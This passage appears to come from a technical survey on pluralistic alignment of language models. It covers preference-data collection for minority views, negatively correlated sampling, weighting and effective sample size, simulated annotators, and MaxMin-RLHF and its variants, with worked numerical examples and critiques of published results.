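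Comparisons between models have the same problem when they include few models. OvertonBench found that models with less political slant covered fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41, and suggests a possible trade-off between neutrality and pluralism. With only seven models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are consistent with a strong trade-off, no trade-off, or the opposite relationship.

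### Comparing a model before and after a correction

Before applying a correction, a developer should write down the population, the groups, the scoring rule, the gain that would count as success, and the largest acceptable loss for any other group. The test questions must be new to the model. They should include contested questions as well as ones with a broad consensus or a factual answer, because a correction shouldn't make the model offer alternative views on arithmetic. In some prompts, the user should state an opinion before asking the question.

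The original and corrected models then answer the same prompts with the same settings. As a control, the original model should answer every prompt twice to show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. As a second control, a third model should receive as much extra training as the corrected model, but on ordinary preference data, because any further tuning changes a model's answers somewhat.

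Raters from each group judge whether their view is present, without knowing which model wrote the answer. If a model makes most of these judgments instead, people should check its decisions on the original and corrected models separately, because a correction can change the style of the answers and thus the judge's error rates. The scoring procedure must also stay fixed. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed OvertonBench's prompt to suit models trained to give a wider range of views, and properly describes the result as an adjusted setting. Scores from an adjusted test are comparable only if the original model is scored on the same test. A correction may also raise coverage just by making answers longer. A second run with a word limit for both models would show how much of the gain remains.

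Suppose a developer tests a correction on 200 prompts and records how many answers represent each of three groups.

| Group | Share of population | Before | After | Prompts gained / lost | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target minority | 10% | 10% | 25% | 36 / 6 | +15 ± 6.0 |
| Second minority | 10% | 30% | 24% | 10 / 22 | −6 ± 5.5 |
| Majority | 80% | 80% | 75% | 8 / 18 | −5 ± 4.9 |

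*Hypothetical results, with 95% margins.*

Because both models answered the same prompts, the margin depends on the prompts whose result changed:

margin = 1.96 × √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n

This gives 6.0 points for the target minority. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give 7.3 points, so pairing makes the test more precise without requiring more answers.

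The correction clearly helped its target group and probably harmed the second minority, which a test of the target group alone would have missed. It succeeded by the MaxMin objective, since the lowest group score rose from 10% to 24%, but failed by the population average, which fell from 68% to 64.9%. Because the verdict depends on the criterion, the developer has to choose one before seeing the results.

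The test is less informative about the majority, whose loss could be anywhere from close to zero to almost 10 points. If the developer had promised that no group would lose more than 8 points, 200 prompts would be too few to confirm that it kept the promise. About 600 prompts would narrow the majority's margin of error to under 3 points, which would be enough to confirm it if the measured loss stayed at 5 points.

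## Collecting feedback that contains minority preferences

When an audit shows that a view is missing, recruiting annotators who hold it is rarely enough, because annotators can choose only among the answers they see. Suppose 10% of annotators would like a religious reply to the message "I'm struggling with a loss", and 15% of the sets of candidate replies include one. Of 1,000 choices, about 15 will record that preference. Doubling the minority's share of the annotators would raise the count to 30, while putting a religious reply in 60% of the sets would raise it to 60 with the same annotators.

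Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured both percentages in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, for answers that express traditional values, before and after changing how a model generates the candidates.

### What people prefer and what models offer

The study began with a survey of 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match the national populations. Each person read 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose the best of four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers had picked the other three by hand, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one from in between.

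Most sets used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual choice). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (tolerance, equality, a say in public life). A traditional or survival-oriented choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expressive one 1. The researchers then averaged each person's choices. The countries hardly differed. In each one, the averages clustered around the balanced middle, but many people fell in each of the four corners formed by the two scales.

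Next, 21 models, all since superseded, answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% leaned further toward tradition or survival than any model did.

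This does not mean that the models fail 59% of people. The researchers left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which was usually at the secular-rational or self-expression end. Americans picked that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Leaving it out also makes individual scores noisy. An American saw about 14 sets across the two scales, so roughly three choices per scale remained. Someone with no leaning who made three random picks would land on the traditional side 37% of the time. But chance cannot explain why 21 models lean the same way. When the researchers put the default choices back, every country still had a sizable share of people on the survival side.

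The results for sets of four matter more for collecting preference data, since four is the usual maximum number of candidates. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the four answers was traditional or survival-oriented. On average across models, 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If a model gives traditional answers at the same rate on every prompt, the 15% figure implies that about 4% of its answers are traditional, and an annotator would have to read 23 answers for a 60% chance of seeing one.

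Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help, but changing the language sometimes did. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way as in English but less strongly, and in Hindi some models switched to traditional and survival-oriented answers. The researchers suggest that translating answers from another language could add variety, but they did not test this.

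### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, by sending the model the same prompt several times. If the model gives a traditional answer a quarter of the time, 68% of independent sets of four will contain at least one traditional answer. If the four answers always share the same values, only 25% will. If exactly one answer in each set is traditional, every set will contain one, although the overall rate is still a quarter. Negatively correlated sampling is meant to approximate this last case by making each kind of answer less likely once the set already contains one.

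Zhang and colleagues do this with a prompt:

1. The developer sends the user's message once, with an instruction to write four answers "that represent diverse values" and to mark where each begins.
2. The model writes the answers one after another. Because the earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing, the later ones tend to differ from them.
3. A program splits the text into four answers, and annotators choose among them as usual.

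For their published dataset, the researchers also told the model to make each answer self-contained and to leave out openings that name a perspective, so that annotators would judge the answers by their content rather than by a perspective's name.

One user wrote only that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat. GPT-4o's four independent answers all began with "Of course!" With the new instruction, one answer suggested talking through the unfinished task, and another praised slowing down.

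The instruction doesn't mention any particular values, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. Since 40% of sets still had no traditional answer, a developer who already knows which view is missing should ask for it explicitly and have people who hold that view check that the answer expresses it fairly.

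The researchers then tested whether better candidates lead to better training. They took about 5,500 prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent ones from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original ones from 21 models, and negatively correlated ones from Llama alone. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best fit one of the four values. The researchers then tried four ways to move two Llama models toward that value: putting ten examples in the prompt, training the model to imitate the chosen answers (supervised fine-tuning), DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. GPT-4o compared the tuned models with the originals on new prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no change.

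| Method | Traditional: 21 models | Traditional: negatively correlated | Survival: 21 models | Survival: negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 52% | 59% | 52% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 71% | 60% | 78% |
| DPO | 53% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| GRPO | 59% | 79% | 62% | 88% |

*Win rates of the tuned Llama-3.3-70B over the original, by source of the candidates.*

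One model with a better prompt beat 21 models with the usual prompt, which makes sense if different models give much the same answers. The improvement was smaller for secular-rational values, where win rates reached 54 to 70%. Putting examples in the prompt was the weakest method. It moved the smaller Llama model away from survival values, to a win rate of 43%, below the 49% it had with PRISM's original answers.

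GPT-4o both labeled the data and scored the outcome. Using the same judge throughout keeps the comparison between candidate sets fair, but the models may have learned GPT-4o's idea of traditional values rather than the idea held by people with those values. The researchers labeled 120 comparisons by hand, and GPT-4o's judgments matched these labels 86% of the time for traditional values and 78% for survival values. A model can also have a high win rate and still be useless. In some runs with a weak KL penalty, models answered "no" to almost everything or drifted into counting, so the researchers had to strengthen the penalty. Each run pushed a model toward a single value, so the experiment does not show what happens when one dataset contains labels from annotators with opposite preferences.

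The two scales leave out most of what people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their positive result weaker than their negative one. A method that cannot learn preferences on two such broad scales will probably miss narrower preferences too, but one that can may still fail elsewhere.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers told annotators to rely only on their own opinions, whereas many projects give annotators a rubric. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, which helps distinguish unusual values from mistakes. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it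 easier to identify people who consistently disagree with the majority. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, but a view held by 10% of annotators still has a 35% chance of having no supporter in a group of ten.

Recruitment fell short of the plan. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English. In the United States, only 8% of annotators had no education beyond high school. A second round of recruitment targeted the missing groups. The researchers then selected 2,215 people, roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education as well.

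The shared prompts, which many people judged, leave out much of what minorities are most likely to disagree with the majority about. The researchers told the model that wrote these prompts to avoid politics, health and human rights, although annotators could raise those subjects in prompts of their own.

In an earlier pilot with about 200 people per country, participants who liked none of the answers could describe the one they wanted. Any preference dataset could include this option, which records views that no sampling method has produced.

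### The price of extra weight

Even with good candidates, a small group supplies few of the judgments. Suppose a dataset contains 900 comparisons by majority annotators and 100 by minority annotators, and the developer wants both groups to have equal influence. Giving each minority comparison a weight of 9 achieves this but makes estimates less precise. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted comparisons that would estimate an average equally well, is

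(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which here is 1,800² / (900 × 1² + 100 × 9²) = 3,240,000 / 9,000 = 360. Nearly two thirds of the precision is gone, because half of the result now rests on 100 comparisons. Copying each minority comparison nine times does the same thing less visibly. The file then has 1,800 rows but no new information.

Oversampling avoids this loss by collecting more comparisons from the small group, but a developer who later wants the population average has to give the minority's comparisons less weight than the majority's.

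| Majority / minority comparisons | Effective size, groups weighted equally | Effective size, groups weighted 90 to 10 | Margin for the minority's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 360 | 1,000 | ± 9.8 points |
| 750 / 250 | 750 | 893 | ± 6.2 points |
| 500 / 500 | 1,000 | 610 | ± 4.4 points |

*What 1,000 comparisons can estimate. The last column is the 95% margin for a choice rate near 50%.*

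The option in the middle row is a sensible default for a developer who has not chosen a fairness criterion, since it serves both purposes fairly well.

### Equal weight can cancel both groups out

Giving two opposed groups equal weight does not make a single reward model represent both. Suppose the majority chooses A over B 90% of the time and the minority does so 10% of the time. With equal weights, the pooled rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The reward gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the reward model scores A and B equally, and training does not change the odds between them. If the starting model gives A 95% of the time, the tuned model will too.

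In practice the reward gap will not be exactly zero, because with an effective sample of 360 the pooled rate has a typical sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. An error of that size in A's favor produces a gap of 0.063. If the model gave A half the time before tuning, it then gives A 65% of the time at beta 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at beta 0.01. With the weights, either group is about equally likely to win, whereas the majority was certain to win without them. The losing group's preference still disappears from the model's output. Representing both groups requires separate group rewards or a different training objective.

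Weighting comparisons equally can also hide a compromise. If one group always ranks three answers A, B, C and the other always ranks them C, B, A, every pair ties at 50%, and B gains nothing from being acceptable to everyone. Ratings such as 10, 7 and 0 from one group and 0, 6 and 10 from the other would reveal the compromise, because B has the highest average. Xu and colleagues warn that pairwise choices tend to favor assertive answers, and they recommend collecting ratings, comparisons and written feedback together.

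### Rating scales, disagreement and demographics

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how such choices affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale. The answers came from an uncensored model. The researchers sometimes told it to write as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, which is another way to put different views in front of annotators.

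The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in several ways, trained seven models on each version with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
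| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

*Average change across seven models, relative to no tuning.*

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale reduced it 22% more than the two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a signal worth preserving. But averaging, which hides who dissented, did almost as well as keeping every rating. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping degrees of judgment, whether or not minority views are preserved. Requiring unanimous ratings did poorly because raters differed by at least one point in about 85% of cases, so most of the data was discarded.

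The comparison of scales is also indirect, because the researchers did not observe how people answer a yes-or-no question. They converted five-point ratings to coarser ones and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. And a less toxic model does not necessarily represent more people.

The demographic differences are real but smaller than they sound, because the paper reports them as differences in odds. It describes men as rating answers 18% less toxic than women did, but if a woman has a 50% chance of giving a higher toxicity rating, a comparable man has a 45% chance. Similarly, if White participants have a 50% chance of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, Black participants have a 59% chance, and if liberals have a 50% chance, conservatives have a 56% chance.

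These differences carried over into training. Models trained on ratings by liberals scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on ratings by conservatives. Models trained on White participants' ratings outscored those trained on Black participants' ratings by a similar margin, and training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. However, GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard. The model trained on Black participants' ratings may still have been better by their own standard, which only they could have judged. Members of the same group also disagreed with one another, with agreement about toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

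### Deciding whom to ask next

A developer who cannot afford to ask everyone about everything can let a language model predict most of the choices and pay people for the rest. Ding and colleagues propose welfare-aware preference acquisition, which uses a welfare function to decide which questions deserve a human answer. For each person and question, the priority is roughly

(expected error of the predicted choice) × (person's weight) × (person's current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

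The method estimates the error by comparing one model's prediction with the average prediction of three others. If the first model assigns a 90% probability to someone preferring A and the others average 50%, the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41. If the first model also predicts 50%, the error is 0.25. Collecting feedback is therefore more urgent when a confident prediction differs from the other models' average than when the prediction is near 50%.

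The developer sets the weights. In the last factor, a score of 1 means every label is right. With ρ at −5, a person with a score of 0.75 gets about twice the priority of one with 0.90. After choosing a question, the program updates that person's score and chooses the next question, and it repeats this until the budget runs out.

Ding and colleagues tested the method mainly on synthetic personas, revealing stored answers instead of asking people. With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, the average score rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.85 when questions were chosen at random. The score for the worst-represented tenth rose from about 0.78 to 0.87, compared with 0.82 for random choice. With ρ at 1, doubling the weight of an arbitrary 10% of personas raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points, but it used over a third of the budget and made everyone else less well represented.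 Lowering ρ to −5 recovered part of that loss.

DPO on the mixed labels closed 75 to 86% of the gap in average accuracy between training on predictions alone and training on the true labels, while the best rival method closed 50 to 59%. But the fairness settings hardly affected whom the trained model served. In the two collections where they were varied, switching among four combinations of weight and ρ changed each measure by at most 0.13 percentage points for people in the training data. The method found more useful questions, but it is much less certain that it can steer the benefits toward a chosen group after training.

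The rule can also miss the people it is meant to help. Suppose all the models are 90% sure that someone prefers A, but the person would actually choose B nine times in ten. The estimated error is only 0.09 but the true error is 0.73, so the program is unlikely ever to collect that person's answer. Members of a minority that every model misjudges in the same way are especially likely to be missed. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen questions would give a developer a chance to find them.

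A model can predict two groups' labels about equally well even when the groups disagree with each other. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which divides a fixed number of human labels among groups, gives an example from a hate speech dataset about Brexit. One group of annotators applied the positive label to 5% of items and the other to 21%, but a model's error rates for the two groups were 17% and 21%, a difference that chance could explain. Developers should therefore measure a model's errors for each group before deciding how to divide the human labels.

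### Simulated annotators

Some developers would replace human annotators with language models altogether, and they have a good argument when the goal is to estimate a group's average opinion. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that language models often predicted a subgroup's average judgment better than human annotators did, even annotators from that subgroup. The advantage was clearest when the budget allowed only a few annotators.

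Suppose ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a model's estimate of the group's average is always off by 0.4 points. A single member's rating is typically off by 1 point, and the mean of four members' ratings by 0.5, so the model's estimate is more accurate. With seven members, the mean is typically off by 0.38 and is more accurate than the model's estimate. Asking more members keeps reducing the error, while asking the model again does not.

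The same paper found conditions in which people kept their advantage, using a test that separates sensitivity to a particular group from general skill at annotation. A developer needs that sensitivity for a minority whose views differ from everyone else's. A group average also gives little information about which members disagree with it.

Common checks on simulated annotators can make this problem worse. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates pools of ten annotators in two groups, and tests whether a model's labels can replace a person's without reducing agreement in the pool. Models that followed the larger group usually passed. When the larger group dominated the pool, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer random errors than the humans. To see why, suppose nine people always say yes and one always says no. The average person agrees with 80% of the others.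 A model that always says yes agrees with 90% of the pool, while one that always says no agrees with 10%.

*PLURAL* (2026) combines real people's answers to an international values survey with comparisons written by a language model. For each respondent in a sample from 20 countries, the model receives the person's demographic profile and survey answers, then writes a prompt, a response the person should prefer and an alternative. Every comparison therefore includes a view based on a real person's answers rather than guessed from demographics alone. But the model still has to guess how an attitude toward religion, for example, would affect that person's choice between two pieces of advice. The researchers checked the data by hand for stereotypes and faithfulness to the survey, but they could not verify which response each person would actually prefer, because the survey didn't cover those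 responses.

Simulated annotators are safest for drafting candidate answers and finding questions on which people probably disagree. Before replacing a minority group's labels with simulated ones, a developer should have real members judge new questions and check whether the model agrees with them as often as they agree with one another. For example, if two members agree on 75% of the questions but the model agrees with a member on only 60%, the group still needs human annotators.

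## Training for the group the model serves worst

Preference data can contain a minority's choices and still produce a model that doesn't reflect them. A single reward fitted to the pooled data averages those choices away, and giving two opposed groups equal weight can cancel out both groups' preferences. An alternative is to fit a separate reward for each group and train the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues turned this idea, the MaxMin objective, into a training method called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. The method is weak with small groups, and much of the later work tries to fix this.

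### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method has to know which annotators belong together. If the developer has no group labels, a procedure called expectation-maximization can infer them:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one rough reward model for each.
2. For every annotator, the program calculates how probable each reward model makes that person's choices, and assigns the annotator to the model with the highest probability.
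3. The program refits each reward model to the comparisons of its own annotators.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose an annotator has made ten choices, and one reward model gives each a probability of 0.8 while the other gives each 0.4. Together, the choices are 1,024 (2^10) times as probable under the first model, so the annotator clearly fits that model's group. Real groups' preferences overlap more. If one group picks the longer answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, even a program with perfect reward models would put 19% of annotators in the wrong group after 19 comparisons each, the median in PRISM. With 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, that share falls to about 5%.

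Reinforcement learning comes next. At each step, the program calculates the average reward each group's model gives the current answers, then updates the language model to raise the lowest average. The usual KL penalty still applies. The group with the lowest average can change after any update.

In the earlier example, the majority values answers A, B and C at 10, 7 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 6 and 10. If the model starts by giving each answer a third of the time, the majority averages 5.67 and the minority 5.33, so the first update is for the minority. It makes C more likely and A less likely. That leaves the majority with the lower score, so the next update does the reverse. The two updates mostly cancel for A and C, but both make B more likely because each group values B above its current average. The model therefore moves toward the compromise, even though each update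 is meant to help only one group.

### MaxMin as a search for weights

*MPO* (2025) relates MaxMin-RLHF to multi-objective RLHF, which trains a model on a fixed weighted average of several rewards. MaxMin training amounts to using the weights that make the best achievable score as low as possible, so the developer doesn't have to choose them.

This matters because the right weights can be hard to guess. In the earlier case, equal weights for two opposed groups left A at 95%. If each group's reward is 1.1 for its favorite answer and −1.1 for the other, then at beta 0.1, putting 55% of the weight on the minority lowers A to 68%, and putting 60% lowers it to 19%. MaxMin training settles at a minority weight of 56.7%, where each answer appears half the time and both groups get the same average reward.

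As with any MaxMin method, this result ignores the groups' sizes but would change if someone added a constant to one group's rewards.

A developer who already has a model tuned for each group may not need to train another. A tuned model's probabilities are exponential in the reward, so the developer can raise each group model's probabilities to the power of that group's weight, multiply them together, and rescale. This gives the same result as training on the weighted reward. *MPO*'s title describes its method as a "post-processing framework for mixing", which avoids repeating the training for every new set of weights.

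### What the experiments tested

In the smaller of two experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write movie reviews for two simulated groups. The 80% majority preferred positive reviews, as judged by an automatic classifier, and the 20% minority preferred short ones, as judged by a length rule. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

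A single review can satisfy everyone's preferences, so the failure of the pooled reward is odd. If the majority is indifferent to length, it picks the shorter of two equally positive reviews half the time, and the pooled rate for the shorter one is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. At beta 0.1, that should be enough for about 98% of choices to go to the shorter review. Something other than averaging must have contributed, perhaps a link between length and praise in the training data or a reward model too crude to separate them.

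The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed preferences. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The second pair contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and the third contrasted friendly answers with unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators, with these preferences as its instructions. It also judged the results on 50 prompts by comparing each tuned model's answers with the original model's.

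| Training | Pooled reward's accuracy, majority | Pooled reward's accuracy, minority | Win rate, expert-level | Win rate, informative | Win rate, unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 44.0% | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
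| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

*Ratios are majority to minority annotators. The accuracies are for the school-level and expert-level groups. The last three columns give each minority's win rate against the original model.*

Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy for the minority occurs at a ratio of only 2 to 1, where it falls from 70% to 49%. At 10 to 1 it is 42%, worse than chance. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss this. At 10 to 1, overall accuracy fell from 68.6% to 56.8% on a test set with equal numbers from both groups. On a test set with the same 10-to-1 ratio as the training data, it would have been 68.9%, slightly higher than with balanced groups.

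The win rates are weaker evidence for MaxMin-RLHF than they look. Chakraborty and colleagues highlight a gain of over 33% for minorities, which is the relative increase from 45.1% to 60.0%. But they describe running the clustering on evenly divided annotators and give no ratio for the MaxMin results, so the fairest comparison is with the balanced pooled model. MaxMin's average advantage across the three minorities is 4.3 points over that model and 11.8 points over the 10-to-1 models. With 50 prompts per group, an average of three such differences has a margin of error of about 11 points if the results are independent. MaxMin therefore shows no clear gain over the balanced model, and its advantage over the 10-to-1 models barely exceeds the margin.

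One MaxMin model also beat the original more than half the time for groups with opposite preferences. It won 57.5% of the time for people who wanted school-level answers and 60.0% for people who wanted expert-level ones. It won 57.8% for those who wanted friendliness and 55.6% for those who wanted the opposite. An answer might explain something simply and then add technical detail, but it can hardly be both friendlier and less friendly than another. If the gains are real, some of them probably come from qualities that GPT-4 favors under any instruction, such as clarity or completeness.

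Expectation-maximization sorted every simulated annotator correctly after four rounds. This was an easy case, with two equal groups whose members all followed the same short instruction.

### The impossibility lemma

Chakraborty and colleagues base their claim that a pooled reward cannot serve diverse groups on a lemma, the lower bound on reward mismatch mentioned earlier. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2024, the minimum distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of a group's own reward is

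(1 / 2D) × sum over other groups of (their share × distance between their choice probabilities and the group's)

where D is a limit on the size of the features the reward model uses. The lemma is false for more than two groups.

With two groups, the distances in this sum are exact. In the 90–10 example, the pooled rate is 0.9 and the minority's rate is zero, so they are 0.9 apart. This distance equals the majority's share, 0.9, times the distance between the two groups, which is 1.

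With three groups, differences can cancel. Suppose three groups of equal size choose A 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. The pooled rate is 50%, so the pooled reward fits the middle group perfectly and the true mismatch is zero. But the sum for that group is 1/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, so the lemma wrongly gives a positive minimum. The proof wrongly drops absolute values, which treats differences in opposite directions as if they always added up.

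A revision from December 2024 corrects the lemma and thanks Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding the bug. The new minimum for a group is

(1 / 4D) × (1 − the group's share) × (its distance from a reference group − the largest distance of any other group from that reference)

and it applies only when the last bracket is positive. In words, the group has to stand farther from some reference group than everyone else does.

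The correction changes which groups the lemma covers. In the earlier example, three groups with 60%, 35% and 5% of the data choose A with probability 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85. With the largest group as the reference, the 35% group is 0.70 away and the 5% group only 0.05. Before the division by 4D, the lemma's minimum distance from the pooled rate for the 35% group is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, close to the true distance of 0.45. For the 5% group, the bracket is negative whichever reference we choose, so the lemma guarantees nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues call the most distant group the minority in their proof, which in this example is the 35% group, seven times the size of the smallest group.

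The theorem that follows still seems to contain a slip. It converts the distance between rewards into a loss for the group. The derivation requires squaring that distance, but the final formula omits the square. In the example, 0.42 should be 0.18, so the stated minimum loss is more than twice what the proof supports.

Even with both corrections, "impossibility" is a strong word for the result, which compares a shared model with one tuned for a single group. When groups want opposite things, any shared model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, will fall short of that standard for at least one group. The lemma is a good reason to examine distant groups separately, but it isn't evidence that MaxMin training serves them well.

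### Shifting weight toward the highest loss

Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to DPO and so needs no reward models. (It shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, in which a "group" is a set of answers to one prompt.) As Srewa and colleagues describe it, the method measures the loss separately for each group of people and shifts weight toward the groups with a high loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the choice the person made. A lower loss is better, and pure guessing gives ln 2, or about 0.693.

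A standard way to shift weight is to multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × loss) and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With a step size of 0.5, one round changes the weights to 44% and 56%. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the second group would have 92% of the weight. In practice, its loss should fall as training favors it, and the weights stop changing when the losses are equal.

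This is less extreme than MaxMin-RLHF, which makes each update for one group alone. It also accounts for differences in what the groups prefer. Ramesh and colleagues test a simpler variant that uses importance sampling to offset unequal amounts of data, but Srewa and colleagues note that this variant ignores those differences.

Like accuracy, loss depends partly on how predictable a group is. For the earlier groups whose members agree 90% and 65% of the time, the lowest possible losses are 0.325 and 0.647. If the model's losses on them are 0.60 and 0.65, training will favor the second group, although the model can hardly improve for it. Training would be better directed if the developer subtracted each group's achievable loss from its current loss. The developer can estimate the achievable loss by training a model on that group's data alone.

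Using DPO also implicitly makes the starting model the standard of fairness. In the earlier example, two groups have opposite preferences and the starting model gives A 95% of the time. DPO's implied reward depends on how far the tuned model has moved from the starting model, so the two groups' losses are equal, at 0.693, only when it hasn't moved at all. If the model can't tell which group is asking, minimizing the higher loss therefore leaves A at 95%, whereas MaxMin-RLHF lowered it to 50%. Both methods are meant to train for the worst-off group, but the DPO version could preserve a bias in the starting model that a developer wants to correct.

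### When the worst-served group is small

MaxMin training requires an accurate reward for the group it is meant to help. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the movie review experiment with different group sizes and found that the minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups came close to parity only once the minority's share reached about 20%, the same share as in the original experiment.

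The reward learned for a smaller group is less accurate because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 20% minority supplies 2,000 and a 1% minority supplies 100, so the smaller group's reward has about 4.5 times the error. Reinforcement learning then makes this worse by searching for answers that score well, including those that score well only because of errors in the reward.

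SharedRep-RLHF reduces the number of weights it must estimate from each group's comparisons alone. Suppose the reward model describes every answer with 2,048 numbers. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate weight for every number for each group, and 100 comparisons cannot determine 2,048 weights. SharedRep-RLHF inserts a small layer that combines the numbers into a few traits, perhaps five, and fits this layer to everyone's comparisons. Each group then needs only one weight per trait. In the paper's theory, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so with five traits, only four weights need to be estimated for the minority.

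For example, the model can learn what brevity and warmth look like from the whole dataset, so the minority's comparisons only have to show that its members care mostly about brevity. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that under this scheme the error bound shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of the group. They assume that the developer already knows who belongs to which group and that each group's reward is a mixture of the shared traits.

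That second assumption is the most doubtful for a minority perspective. If a trait matters in only 1% of the data, a layer with room for five traits will probably learn five others. Direct opposition is also a problem when weights can't be negative. Suppose the majority likes appeals to tradition and the minority dislikes them. The model then needs a separate trait for the absence of these appeals, which it has to learn mostly from the minority's few comparisons. Allowing negative weights avoids this, because a negative weight on the original trait can express the dislike.

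The experiments covered movie reviews, single-turn dialogue and mathematical reasoning. Mukherjee and colleagues report that SharedRep-RLHF improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%, with the clearest gains when the minority was very small, down to 1% of the data. But on mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF did worse than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority reached 15% and 20%. This fits the theory, since a larger group has enough data to fit its own reward, and forcing its preferences into a few shared traits can then discard useful detail. The method is therefore most suitable when minority data is scarce, and a developer with a larger minority has reason to test both.

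PA-RLHF, another method for training on several groups' preferences, was tested on three simulated groups of equal size. Good results with equal groups cannot show whether a method protects a small one.

Scarce data also makes it harder to tell which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the data MaxMin training needs beyond ordinary RLHF can grow with the fourth power of 1/gap, where the gap measures how clearly the groups differ in how concentrated their preferences are. Halving the gap can therefore require 16 times as many extra comparisons. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the lowest-reward group is the one whose preferred answers are the most spread out. A group may therefore come last partly because its members have weak or varied preferences, which most people would not call being badly served.

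### Weighting every group

APPA, a method from Srewa and colleagues that uses the fairness index discussed earlier, includes every group in every update. It is designed for federated training, in which groups keep their preference data private. A central server sends the model's answers to each group, and each group returns only its rewards.

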